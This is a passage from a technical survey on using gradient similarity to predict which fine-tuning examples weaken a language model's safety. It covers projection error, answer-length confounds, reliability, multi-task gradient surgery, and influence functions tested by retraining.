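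With $m = 8{,}192$ the error is about 0.011, and with $m = 1{,}024$ it is about 0.031. Xia and colleagues found that the larger error mattered little for data selection. In a single run at each size, the average benchmark score was 49.7 with 8,192 numbers per example and 48.4 with 1,024, compared with 46.0 for random selection. Such errors are tolerable when picking the top few percent of a large pool, but they can change the sign of a particular example's cosine if it is close to zero. To reduce the error to 0.001, a developer would need to keep a million numbers per example.

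### Cosines near zero

Real cosines can be smaller than the projection error. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, studied which ordinary training examples weaken a model's safety. They computed gradients for 500 examples from Dolly, a public set of harmless instructions and answers, and compared them with the "reversion direction", which is the pretrained model's weights minus the aligned model's weights. Over all parameters, the cosines were about 0.006. A projection error of 0.011 would hide a cosine that small.

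Bach and colleagues attribute the small values to the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If both vectors have length 1, their entries are typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so the cosine is a sum of $d$ products of size about $1/d$ with random signs. Most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, which is 0.000026 for 1.5 billion parameters and 0.000012 for 7 billion.

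A cosine of 0.006 is therefore more than 200 times the size expected by chance between random vectors. It can also matter in practice. For a gradient of length 4, close to the average Bach and colleagues report for their middle group of examples, a parameter change of length 1 at this cosine would change the loss by 0.024.

Beating the random baseline is a weak result, however, because gradients are not random vectors. Any two pieces of English text probably share some gradient structure, even if neither concerns safety. Control examples that differ from the originals only in the property under study give a more useful comparison. One such control shuffles the answers among the prompts, which keeps the texts and their lengths but breaks the link between question and answer. Chen and colleagues use another, which holds the prompt fixed and changes the target. A third would keep the refusal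 fixed and change the prompt. If "What is the capital of France?" followed by a refusal gives a gradient as close to the safety gradient as a request for bomb instructions followed by the same refusal, the similarity comes from the words of the refusal. Chen and colleagues note that refusals are often highly repetitive, so this is a real possibility.

Bach and colleagues took a different approach. Their TopK-Cosine keeps only the $k$ parameters that differ most between the pretrained and aligned models, and computes the cosine on those:

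$$\text{TopK-Cos}(g, r) = \frac{\langle g_{I_k},\, r_{I_k}\rangle}{\lVert g_{I_k}\rVert\,\lVert r_{I_k}\rVert}.$$

Here $r$ is the reversion direction and $I_k$ is the list of the $k = 1{,}000$ entries where $r$ is largest in absolute value. They applied it to separate parts of the model and compared the fifth of the examples with the longest gradients to the middle fifth. In the value matrix of a Qwen2.5 model's last attention layer, the average was 0.119 for the longest fifth and 0.104 for the middle fifth.

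These values are higher than 0.006, but the chance level is higher too. With 1,000 parameters, random vectors have a typical cosine of 0.032, so 0.119 is less than four times chance. The ordinary cosine over the whole value matrix was only 0.029, but that matrix has about 390,000 entries in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a chance level of 0.0016, so 0.029 is 18 times chance. TopK-Cosine made the values about four times larger and the chance level twenty times larger.

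The paper also reports correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 between the length of an example's gradient and its TopK-Cosine for parts of the last layer. These correlations do not measure how accurately gradients predict lost safety. Gradient length accounts for 3% to 17% of the variation in direction (the squared correlations). On the Qwen value matrix, gradient length correlated slightly more strongly with the ordinary cosine (0.50) than with TopK-Cosine (0.41). In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.33 for the value matrix, 0.18 for the feed-forward weights, and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for the last layer as a whole. Bach and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and their selection method uses only gradient length.

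Two details make the result harder to interpret. The main text attributes the Qwen figures of 0.119 and 0.104 to the 7-billion-parameter model, but the appendix gives the same figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and describes subtracting that model's weights, so the smaller model seems the more likely source. The sign is a more serious problem. The paper treats positive values as evidence that training on these examples moves the model back towards its pretrained state, but its formula uses the gradient itself, and training steps go against the gradient. Unless the code reverses the sign, a positive value means a step away from the pretrained weights.

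### Answer length

Bach and colleagues also examined what kinds of example have long gradients, using 10,000 Dolly examples and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Group of examples | Average answer length (tokens) | Average loss | Average gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short gradients | 201.7 | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| Middle | 54.6 | 2.33 | 3.89 |
| Long gradients | 11.5 | 5.23 | 16.77 |

The examples with long gradients mostly had short answers. Classification made up 28.6% of them, and questions about a supplied text another 15.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that these examples clash with the model's format, since an aligned model tends to write at length and the target answers are short. A long gradient here is weak evidence that the content is unusual, let alone unsafe.

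Averaging explains some of the effect. The usual loss for an answer is the mean over its tokens, so the gradient is a mean of token gradients. If the token gradients point in fairly independent directions, the length of their mean falls with the square root of the number of tokens. The answers in the first group are 17.5 times as long as those in the last, which would make their gradients about 4.2 times shorter. Their loss is also lower by a factor of 3.1, which usually means a smaller error to correct. Multiplying the two factors gives 13, close to the actual ratio of 12.4. The match is partly luck, because token gradients are not independent and gradient length is not strictly proportional to loss, but averaging and loss together seem able to explain most of the difference.

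Wang and colleagues examined the loss token by token to explain why short answers have a higher average loss. The first token is hard to predict because an answer can begin in many ways. The marker that ends the answer is also hard to predict when it comes early, because the model assigns a higher probability to continuing. If these two tokens each had a loss of 6 and every other token had a loss of 1, the average loss would be 3 for a five-token answer and 1.05 for a 200-token answer. In Dolly, Wang and colleagues found losses from 2 to 12 for answers of 4 to 9 tokens, and mostly from 1 to 4 for longer ones.

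The pattern also appears outside Dolly and supervised fine-tuning. *Influence Distillation* reports a negative correlation between gradient length and answer length at every checkpoint it examined. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same effect in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, where longer answers receive weaker gradients. GRPO therefore reinforces correct answers and penalizes wrong ones more strongly when they are short.

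The inner product still predicts the change in average loss fairly well, since that loss does change more for a short answer. The mistake is to treat the loss as a measure of behaviour and conclude that classification is the skill most at risk. Summing the loss over tokens doesn't solve the problem, because long answers then get the largest gradients.

Wang and colleagues tested how much answer length can distort a ranking. They ranked Dolly examples from riskiest to safest, formed five groups of 1,000 along the ranking, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on each group. They measured each resulting model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully. Their score compares the parameter change from one training example with two directions in parameter space, one towards a harmful model and one towards a safer one.

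| Ranking | Group 1 (highest score) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (lowest score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalizing | 13.1% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 16.9% | 0.6% |
| Normalized in each weight matrix | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Without normalization, the highest-scoring group had answers averaging 12 tokens and did less damage than the middle group. When Wang and colleagues ranked the examples by answer length alone, the shortest group, with about three tokens per answer, did the least damage, with an attack success rate of 1.8%. Short answers received high scores without being especially harmful in this model. However, Bach and colleagues, whose training experiment a later section describes, found that examples with long gradients were the most damaging, so the relation between gradient length and harm probably depends on the model and the training setup.

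The standard remedy is to divide each gradient by its norm, as the cosine does. Xia and colleagues did this because plain inner products favoured short examples and gave markedly worse models. Wang and colleagues normalized within each weight matrix and added up the results, so every matrix counts equally however large its gradient is. After normalizing, though, the score no longer estimates a change in loss. Wang and colleagues justify their score with a Taylor expansion, but the expansion applies to the inner product before normalizing, so the evidence for the final score is their experiment.

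Normalizing also doesn't change the gradient's direction, which can depend on answer length. In a short answer, the opening and the early stop contribute much of the gradient. Many refusals are also short, so the gradients of a short answer and a refusal may have a positive cosine because both train the model to stop early. A long worked solution may appear to conflict with safety because it trains the model to keep going. Leaving the end marker out of the loss is one way to check this.

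A stricter remedy is to compare examples only with others of about the same answer length. Truncating long texts is a weaker remedy. *Spokes* (2026), a study of how to choose pretraining data, truncated every text to 768 tokens before scoring, but the texts selected by gradient still averaged 1,482 tokens before truncation, compared with 1,230 for a random sample. The researchers think this reflects real diversity in the data, which may be right, but truncation alone doesn't rule out an effect of length. It also helps to report how well answer length alone predicts the damage, because the gradients add nothing if length predicts it as well as the conflict score does.

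### Noise and the highest possible correlation

Another set of safety examples, or another worked solution to the same problem, would give somewhat different scores. Split-half reliability measures how different. Divide the safety examples at random into two halves and average the gradients in each. Score every task example against both averages, then compute the correlation $r$ between the two lists of scores. Since the final score uses all the safety examples, it is more reliable than either half, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives its estimated reliability:

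$$\rho_{\text{score}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

Reliability is the share of the variation between examples that would reappear with fresh safety data. The rest is noise, and noise cannot predict anything. The damage that a developer compares the scores with has a reliability of its own, $\rho_{\text{damage}}$. If the two kinds of noise are unrelated, then

$$\lvert \text{observed correlation}\rvert \le \sqrt{\rho_{\text{score}}\;\rho_{\text{damage}}}.$$

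For example, if the two halves correlate at 0.6, the full score has a reliability of 0.75. If the damage has a reliability of 0.48, the highest expected correlation between the score and the damage is 0.6, even if the underlying link is perfect. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then be half the maximum, so the underlying link would be stronger than 0.3 suggests.

The measured damage is often noisier than the per-example score. Suppose safety training lowers a model's success rate on one problem from 70% to 50%. With four sampled answers before training and four after, the measured change has a standard error of 34 percentage points, which is larger than the change itself. With 64 answers before and after, the standard error is 8.5 points. A per-example score may therefore look useless only because the test used too few answers.

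Estimating the safety gradient may take fewer examples than expected, because refusals produce very similar gradients. Chen and colleagues varied the number of harmful requests they used to extract the main refusal directions, and the models they trained with those directions behaved about the same. This evidence is indirect because they compared trained models, not the scores of individual examples.

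A score can be highly reliable without being valid, because an effect of answer length appears in both halves and raises their agreement. Random projection error does the same if both halves use the same table of signs, which is a reason to draw a new table for each half. Splitting the safety examples also does not measure noise from the task side. That noise can be measured by scoring each maths problem with two different correct solutions and comparing the scores.

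### A direction that every example shares

Gradients also have a part in common. Every example in a chat dataset uses the same markers for the turns of the conversation, and a model may need the same small adjustment to tone or layout on all of them. If $m$ is the mean gradient of the task examples, each one is $g_i = m + c_i$, where $c_i$ is what sets the example apart. The score then has two parts:

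$$\langle g_i, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle = \langle m, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle + \langle c_i, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

The first part is the same for every example. It can make the whole benchmark appear to conflict with safety, or hide a conflict in a few examples, but it does not change how the examples rank. With cosines it can also change the ranking, because each example is divided by its own gradient norm.

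Subtracting the mean task gradient removes the part that the examples share, but it also changes what the sign of the inner product means. For example, if the safety gradient is (3, 1) and two task gradients are (3, −1) and (3, 1), the inner products are 8 and 10, so the safety step should lower the loss on both examples. The mean task gradient is (3, 0), and subtracting it changes the inner products to −1 and 1. The first is now negative, although the step should still lower the loss on that example. After subtraction, a negative inner product means that the step affects the example less favorably than average, which is what a developer needs to know to rank problems within a benchmark. To predict whether the loss on a problem will rise, the developer has to keep the shared part.

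## What multi-task learning found about gradient conflict and harm between tasks

Researchers compared the gradients of different tasks several years before the safety work described so far. In multi-task learning, one network trains on several tasks at once, and in continual learning it trains on one task after another. In either setting, training on one task can make the network worse at another, which is called negative transfer. Many researchers suspected that conflicting gradients caused it, and their attempts to remove the conflict are the longest-running test of that idea.

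### Blocking harmful steps

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, store a few examples from every earlier task. Before each update, they compute the gradient $g$ of the current examples and the average gradient $g_k$ of the stored examples from each earlier task $k$. If $\langle g, g_k\rangle \ge 0$ for every $k$, they use $g$ for the update. Otherwise, they replace $g$ with the closest vector that satisfies all of these inequalities. They assume that the loss is nearly linear over one step and that the stored examples represent the old task.

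One test used 20 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After five passes over each task in turn, an ordinary network averaged 43% accuracy across the tasks. The constrained network averaged 89%, the same as an ordinary network trained on all the tasks shuffled together. In another test, on photographs, accuracy rose from 49% to 65% as the memory grew from 200 examples to 5,120, so a better estimate of the old tasks' gradients seems to protect those tasks better.

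Du and colleagues used the same comparison to decide when to train on an auxiliary task, which they added only to help the network learn the main task. At each step, they included the auxiliary gradient if its cosine with the main gradient was zero or positive, and dropped it otherwise. They proved that, with small enough steps, this rule still reaches a point where the main loss stops falling, but they did not prove that it gets there faster. In one of their toy problems, it was slower than training on the main loss alone.

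Du and colleagues also trained image classifiers to recognize one class, with a second class as the auxiliary task. Gradient cosines were mostly negative for unrelated classes, such as a traffic light and a rock python, and higher for similar ones, such as two breeds of sled dog. For the unrelated pairs, ordinary joint training did worse than training on the main class alone. The switch eventually made up the difference, but it did not start blocking the auxiliary task until around step 15,000, which they suggest was partly due to noisy cosine estimates. They also warn that a negative cosine at one step does not show that the auxiliary task will slow down training overall.

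### Gradient surgery

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, wanted every task to improve, so they could not simply drop one. Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If $\langle g_i, g_j\rangle < 0$, it replaces $g_i$ with

$$g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j,$$

which is perpendicular to $g_j$. It does the same to $g_j$, using the original $g_i$, and adds the results. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are. With more than two tasks, PCGrad goes through the other tasks in random order.

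In the earlier worked example, the safety gradient is (2, 0) and the gradient of task example a is (−1, 2), so their inner product is −2. PCGrad changes them to (1.6, 0.8) and (0, 2), which add up to (1.6, 2.8), while the original gradients add up to (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted changes in loss are as follows.

| Step | Safety loss | Loss on a |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gradient alone | −0.40 | +0.20 |
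| Plain sum | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| PCGrad | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The plain sum of the gradients already lowers both losses, even though the gradients conflict. PCGrad lowers them further mainly because its step is longer. If we shorten PCGrad's step to the length of the plain step, it does slightly better than the plain sum on safety and slightly worse on the task.

Yu and colleagues accordingly attribute harm not to conflict alone but to the combination of conflict, a large difference in gradient length, and high curvature, which they call the "tragic triad." Length matters because a plain joint step raises the loss on a only if a's gradient is shorter than the safety gradient's length multiplied by the absolute value of their cosine. In the example, it is not shorter. If the safety gradient were (20, 0), however, the sum would be (19, 2), and its inner product with a's gradient would be −15, so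 the step would raise the loss on a. High curvature adds to the harm because the first-order prediction then overstates the gain on the dominant task and understates the harm to the other.

Their theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves a lower total loss than one plain step. The cosine must be at or below

$$-\frac{2\lVert g_1\rVert\lVert g_2\rVert}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2+\lVert g_2\rVert^2}.$$

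For gradients of equal length, this threshold is −1, so they would have to point in exactly opposite directions. If one is ten times as long as the other, a cosine of −0.2 is enough. The learning rate must also be at least $2/\ell$, where $\ell$ is a lower bound on the curvature along the plain step. If the curvature is roughly constant, a plain step of that size overshoots and does not lower the total loss, so the theorem compares PCGrad with a step that already fails. The theorem does not cover the short steps for which the conflict score is accurate.

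Even so, on a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, PCGrad reportedly learned all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one, while a single network trained in the ordinary way learned fewer than half in either set.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) introduced a different rule, CAGrad, which picks the step that most helps whichever task would improve least. *Beyond Losses Reweighting* (2022) describes CAGrad as choosing the vector $g$ that maximizes the smallest inner product $\langle g_i, g\rangle$ with any task's gradient $g_i$, while keeping $g$ within a set distance of the average gradient.

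### Weighted sums did as well

Two papers from 2022 questioned whether these methods improved on simpler training. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared several of them, including PCGrad, with a plain unweighted sum of the losses. They gave every method standard protections against overfitting. On three image benchmarks and the same robot tasks, none of these methods consistently beat the plain sum. They think the earlier robot baseline was weak because it did not normalize the rewards. On a benchmark with 40 tasks, PCGrad also took about 35 times as long as the plain sum.

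Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also tuned the weights. They trained models to translate from English into two languages at once, varying French's share of the training data from 10% to 90%. For French and Chinese, the results formed a trade-off curve between the two languages. PCGrad and the other special methods reached points on that curve but none beyond it. For French and Romanian, which had far less data, one fixed weighting gave better results on new text in both languages than any special method. A larger model improved the whole curve with a similar amount of compute.

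The worked example helps explain why weighting can replace gradient surgery. The PCGrad step (1.6, 2.8) is exactly 1.5 times the safety gradient plus 1.4 times the task gradient. Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad always just reweights the original gradients, though it can choose new weights at every step. Xin and colleagues found that these weights barely changed in most of their runs.

Another result from Kurin and colleagues gives more direct reason to doubt that conflict causes the harm. GradDrop, an earlier method, randomly removes entries of the task gradients based on whether their signs disagree. On the 40-task benchmark, randomly removing entries regardless of sign worked about as well. The benefit probably came from the added randomness, which reduces overfitting. Kurin and colleagues do not rule out that the plain sum would do worse in other settings.

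### Harm without conflict

If conflict causes negative transfer, the two should at least occur together. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ForkMerge* on DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles. Their two target tasks were recognizing objects in paintings and in quick drawings. The auxiliary task for each was a mixture of the other four styles: photographs, sketches, clip art and infographics.

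They first trained an image classifier on the target task alone for 25,000 steps. From that point they repeatedly drew small batches, computed the cosine between the target and auxiliary gradients, and took a single joint step. They gave the auxiliary gradient a weight of 0, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 or 1. The transfer gain was the target accuracy on images held out from training after the joint step, minus the accuracy after a step with weight 0.

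Plots of transfer gain against gradient cosine, with a cubic curve fitted for each weight, showed only a weak relationship. Some of the worst transfer occurred when the gradients agreed strongly. The weight itself had a large effect. But most of the cosines were close to zero, so the ends of the curves, including the harm at high agreement, rest on relatively few points.

The experiment is also not a fully direct test of the Taylor formula. The formula would use the gradient on the validation images, but Jiang and colleagues used the gradient on a batch of 48 training images. After 25,000 steps on the same task, a gradient from so few images may be mostly noise. They also measured accuracy, which changes only when the prediction for an image switches between right and wrong.

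Their full training runs are harder to dismiss. The table shows accuracy in percent on the two target tasks.

| Training method | Paintings | Quick drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Target task only | 71.8 | 73.0 |
| Plain sum, equal weights | 67.2 | 50.8 |
| PCGrad | 68.2 | 50.4 |
| CAGrad | 69.4 | 53.6 |
| Du and colleagues' switch | 67.6 | 56.6 |
| ForkMerge | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Joint training lowered accuracy on quick drawings by 22 points, and PCGrad recovered none of them. ForkMerge, the paper's own method, trains one copy of the network with the auxiliary tasks and one without. It periodically averages the two copies, choosing the averaging weights by accuracy on the validation images. It avoided the drop in accuracy without using gradient angles.

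Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, varied the amount of conflict over whole training runs by training each of three image tasks alongside different random sets of other tasks. Lower cosines between task gradients went with several signs of poorer optimization, such as a loss that rises more sharply when the parameters move, but had little relation to accuracy on new images. For one task, recognizing kinds of fish, the set with the lowest cosine gave the best accuracy.

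However, their measure is the cosine between one task's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients, which can fall simply because there are more tasks, even when no two of them conflict. For $K$ perpendicular gradients of equal length, the cosine is $1/\sqrt K$, or 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. More tasks also mean more training data.

Negative transfer also occurs outside image recognition even when gradients don't conflict on average. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained a small network to predict several properties of alloys. Joint training lowered the share of variation in hardness the network explained from 83% to 69%, although the reported angles between gradients were 66° to 75°, so their cosines were positive. PCGrad raised that share to 86%. Since PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict, either some individual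 batches conflicted or the improvement came from another difference between the runs.

The angle between gradients does not capture every cause of negative transfer. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) shows in simple models that two tasks with nearly the same correct solution can still harm each other if their inputs vary in different directions. It also shows that a large enough shared layer can fit every task separately, with no transfer between them. This agrees with Xin and colleagues' finding that larger models improved the whole trade-off.

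### Training loss and new data

These results do not contradict the Taylor formula, because most of them measure transfer on new data, whereas the cosine in a multi-task experiment compares two gradients on training data.

Suppose a network has one parameter that captures a real pattern and one that only memorizes noise in the training set. Let the target task's gradient be (1, 3) on the training data and (1, 0) on new data. An auxiliary gradient of (1, −1) conflicts with the training gradient, since their inner product is −2. But its inner product with the gradient on new data is +1, so a descent step along it raises the target task's training loss while improving performance on new data. An auxiliary gradient of (−1, 1) has an inner product of +2 with the training gradient and −1 with the gradient on new data, so a step along it lowers the training loss but makes the network worse on new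 data.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, can act like the first of these auxiliary gradients. Jiang and colleagues repeated their one-step test with such a penalty in place of the auxiliary task, and again found that conflict was not reliably associated with harm. Mueller and colleagues found the same over full training. Joint training generally ended at a higher training loss, as expected from conflict, but large differences in accuracy on new images appeared early, between networks with the same training loss.

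The number of steps matters too. In joint training, the target task's gradient is part of every update, so later steps can repair the damage from an earlier one. A conflict that lasts a few hundred steps may have no effect on the finished network.

### Evidence from language models

Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, found a much closer relation between gradients and transfer. They took three small language models, with 27 million to 203 million parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of 67 English grammar tests. Each test consists of sentence pairs that differ only in one grammatical error. They then measured how each copy's accuracy changed on the other tests. The correlation between gradient cosine and transfer was about 0.7 for all three models, so the cosine accounted for about half of the variation in transfer.

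Several features of this experiment favour the Taylor formula. Fine-tuning lasted at most 20 updates and used plain gradient descent. Each update used all of a test's training sentences, which removes the noise from small batches. The researchers also subtracted the gradient of the incorrect sentence from that of the correct one, which cancelled most of what the two sentences share, and kept only the roughly 5% of parameters where the difference was largest. A similar measure for over-refusal could subtract the gradient for a refusal from the gradient for a helpful answer to the same harmless request.

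Later work on much larger language models scores individual training examples instead of comparing tasks. Wang and colleagues' length-corrected ranking, described earlier, predicted damage in finished 8-billion-parameter models, but only for groups of 1,000 examples.

### From whole tasks to single examples

Safety training often resembles continual learning more than multi-task learning. Huang and colleagues measured the safety tax in runs that trained the model only on safety data, so no task gradient offset the safety gradient. The same is true in the first row of the PCGrad example, where the loss on a rises. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's success with their constraint is therefore more relevant to such runs than PCGrad's failure to beat a weighted sum. If a developer mixes ordinary task data into the safety data, the multi-task results become relevant again, and the mixing proportion may matter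 more than the angle between gradients.

The difference between training data and new data also matters less for single examples. A developer who wants to know whether safety training will hurt a model's performance on a particular maths problem can compute the gradient on that problem, whereas the image experiments used the training gradient to stand in for the gradient on other data. The remaining errors in predicting the loss on that one worked solution come from the size and number of the steps and from the optimizer.

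Other difficulties get worse for single examples. An average can hide conflict in many of its examples, so even a perfect task-level correlation would not show which examples suffer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's constraint has the same limit, because it protects only the average of the stored examples. Single-example outcomes are also noisier. Weber and colleagues measured each transfer on about 150 held-out sentence pairs, which averages out much of the luck in individual answers. A model has to attempt a single maths problem many times to give similar precision.

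## Correcting for curvature, the optimizer and long training: influence functions and data attribution

The conflict score assumes one small step of plain gradient descent, but safety training usually takes many larger steps with Adam. Data attribution researchers face the same problems when they estimate how removing or reweighting training examples would change a model's behavior. They have a correction for each problem and have tested the corrected scores by retraining models.

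### Steps that are too long

In the two-parameter example, the safety step lowers the first parameter by 0.2, and the inner product predicts that the loss on task example b will fall by 0.20. Suppose that b's loss has a second derivative of 40 along that parameter. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion is then ½ × 40 × 0.2² = 0.80, and the total is

$$\Delta L_b \approx -0.20 + 0.80 = +0.60.$$

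The step raises b's loss by three times the predicted decrease. Along the step, the loss falls at first, then curves sharply upward and ends above its starting value. A learning rate below 0.025 would make the step short enough to lower b's loss.

A developer can compute this term without building the matrix of second derivatives, because a modified backpropagation multiplies that matrix by a vector using about as much compute as one more gradient. Taking the step and measuring b's loss again is even easier, since it needs only a forward pass, and it includes all the higher-order terms. Gradients are still useful for dividing the change in loss among the safety examples, and the curvature of the training loss matters for that division.

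### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to trace a model's predictions back to its training data. For a model at the minimum $\theta^*$ of its average loss $J$ over $n$ training examples, an influence function estimates how the loss on task example $i$ would change if training example $s$ had counted slightly more.

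At the minimum, the gradient of $J$ is zero. Adding a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to example $s$ moves the minimum by some vector $\delta$, and the gradient of the new objective must be zero there:

$$\nabla J(\theta^*+\delta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L_s(\theta^*+\delta) = 0.$$

For small $\delta$, the first term is approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $J$. The second is approximately $\varepsilon g_s$. Solving for $\delta$ and multiplying by the task gradient gives

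$$\delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}g_s, \qquad \Delta L_i \approx -\varepsilon\, g_i^\top H^{-1} g_s.$$

Removing the example corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$. In this section, the influence score is $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_s$, and a negative score means that example $s$ harms task $i$. If $H$ is the identity matrix, the score is the plain inner product. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front, and later papers differ on the sign, so comparing scores across papers requires checking which sign means harm.

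The inverse matrix shrinks movement in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because the gradients of the other training examples oppose it. Suppose the training loss has a second derivative of 40 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. The inner product of $s_1 = (3, 1)$ and a = (−1, 2) is −1, but the influence score is −3/40 + 2 = 1.925. A first step on $s_1$ harms a through the first parameter. By the end of training, the other examples have moved that parameter most of the way back, and the remaining change, mostly in the second parameter, helps a.

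Koh and Liang saw a similar effect in a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse matrix, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the classifier recognize a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative, so any two images overlap. With the matrix, many of the 7s turned out to hurt. Refusals also share much of their gradient, so the correction could matter for them too.

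But the influence function still wrongly predicts a benefit for b, with a score of 0.05 for the safety gradient (2, 0). The rise of 0.60 came from the curvature of b's own loss over a long step, whereas $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss and $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The derivation also requires the model to be at a minimum of the loss it was trained on, and a model about to begin safety training is not at a minimum of the safety loss. The influence function is better suited to the finished model, where it estimates which safety examples harmed performance on a given maths problem.

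### Many steps and Adam

TracIn, the method that Garima and colleagues introduced, deals with changing gradients by adding up inner products from several checkpoints, each weighted by its learning rate:

$$\text{TracIn}(i,s) = \sum_t \eta_t\,\langle g_i(\theta_t),\, g_s(\theta_t)\rangle.$$

This treats the effect of every step as permanent. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more exact formula for plain gradient descent. Leaving an example out of one step displaces the parameters, and every later step multiplies the displacement by $(I-\eta H)$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and the curvatures above, a displacement of the first parameter shrinks by 40% per step, so less than 1% is left after ten steps. A displacement of the second parameter shrinks by only 1% per step, so about 90% is left after ten steps.

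If the example contributes to every step, its displacements add up to a geometric series. Near a minimum, where $H$ barely changes, and with a small enough learning rate, the sum is

$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta H)^k = H^{-1},$$

the matrix in the influence function. The conflict score thus describes the first step, and the influence function describes what remains after long training. A real safety run falls somewhere in between.

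Adam adds another complication because it rescales each parameter's step. In LESS, Xia and colleagues replace the training example's gradient with the update Adam would make from it, using the running averages from their warm-up run. They keep the plain gradient for the example whose loss they want to predict. But Adam's running averages also carry an example's effect into later steps, and removing the example changes how Adam scales those steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that includes these effects for AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay. To test it, they left single examples out of single training steps, reran the rest of training, and compared the actual changes in loss with the predictions. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

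| Model and training data | Learning rate | Plain gradient formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

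Using the right optimizer helped in every setting, and a lower learning rate also helped. For Llama, even the better formula ranked examples poorly at a learning rate of 0.000006, which is not high for fine-tuning. Accuracy also fell when more training steps remained after the removal, which is consistent with small errors accumulating.

### Affordable approximations of curvature

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 17 million entries, so its curvature matrix has about 280 trillion. Researchers therefore approximate the curvature matrix, usually by starting from the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the curvature that is never negative in any direction, and adding a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal to make it invertible. Adding this constant is called damping.

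K-FAC approximates the matrix further, using the inputs $a$ and error signals $b$ that make up each token's gradient. It averages $aa^\top$ and $bb^\top$ separately over the data and combines the two averages, which takes 34 million numbers for the matrix above. This assumes that inputs and error signals are unrelated. EK-FAC then corrects the strength of the curvature in each of the resulting directions. *TRAK* instead compresses the gradients by random projection, corrects for curvature among the compressed gradients, and averages over several trained models.

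*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the damped Gauss–Newton matrix to apply influence functions to language models. In *Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that EK-FAC loses accuracy because it treats tokens as independent. They propose a variant that computes curvature over whole sequences.

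### Testing scores by retraining

The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which removes one training example, trains the model again and measures how the loss on a test example changes. Koh and Liang did this for a classifier of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images. For the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on one test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

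Removing one example may change a large model less than random differences between training runs do. Researchers therefore often remove groups of examples and compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw many random subsets of the training data, each missing perhaps 1% of the examples, and train a model on each subset. They predict each model's loss on one test example by adding up the attribution scores of the missing examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, usually averaged over many test examples.

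A high LDS does not show that the scores would rank maths problems correctly by how much safety training harms them, because that ranking also requires the predicted losses to be the right size. Multiplying all the scores for one problem by ten would leave its LDS unchanged but could move that problem to the top of the ranking.

Early tests on neural networks gave poor results. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) trained tiny networks on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. Influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining when the network used weight decay, but only 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth lowered it too. The networks were small enough to compute the curvature matrix exactly, so approximating it was not the main problem.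 Basu and colleagues partly blame the sharper curvature of deeper networks. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, even the leave-one-out results were noisy. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) later examined whether the validation procedures were at fault, in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*.

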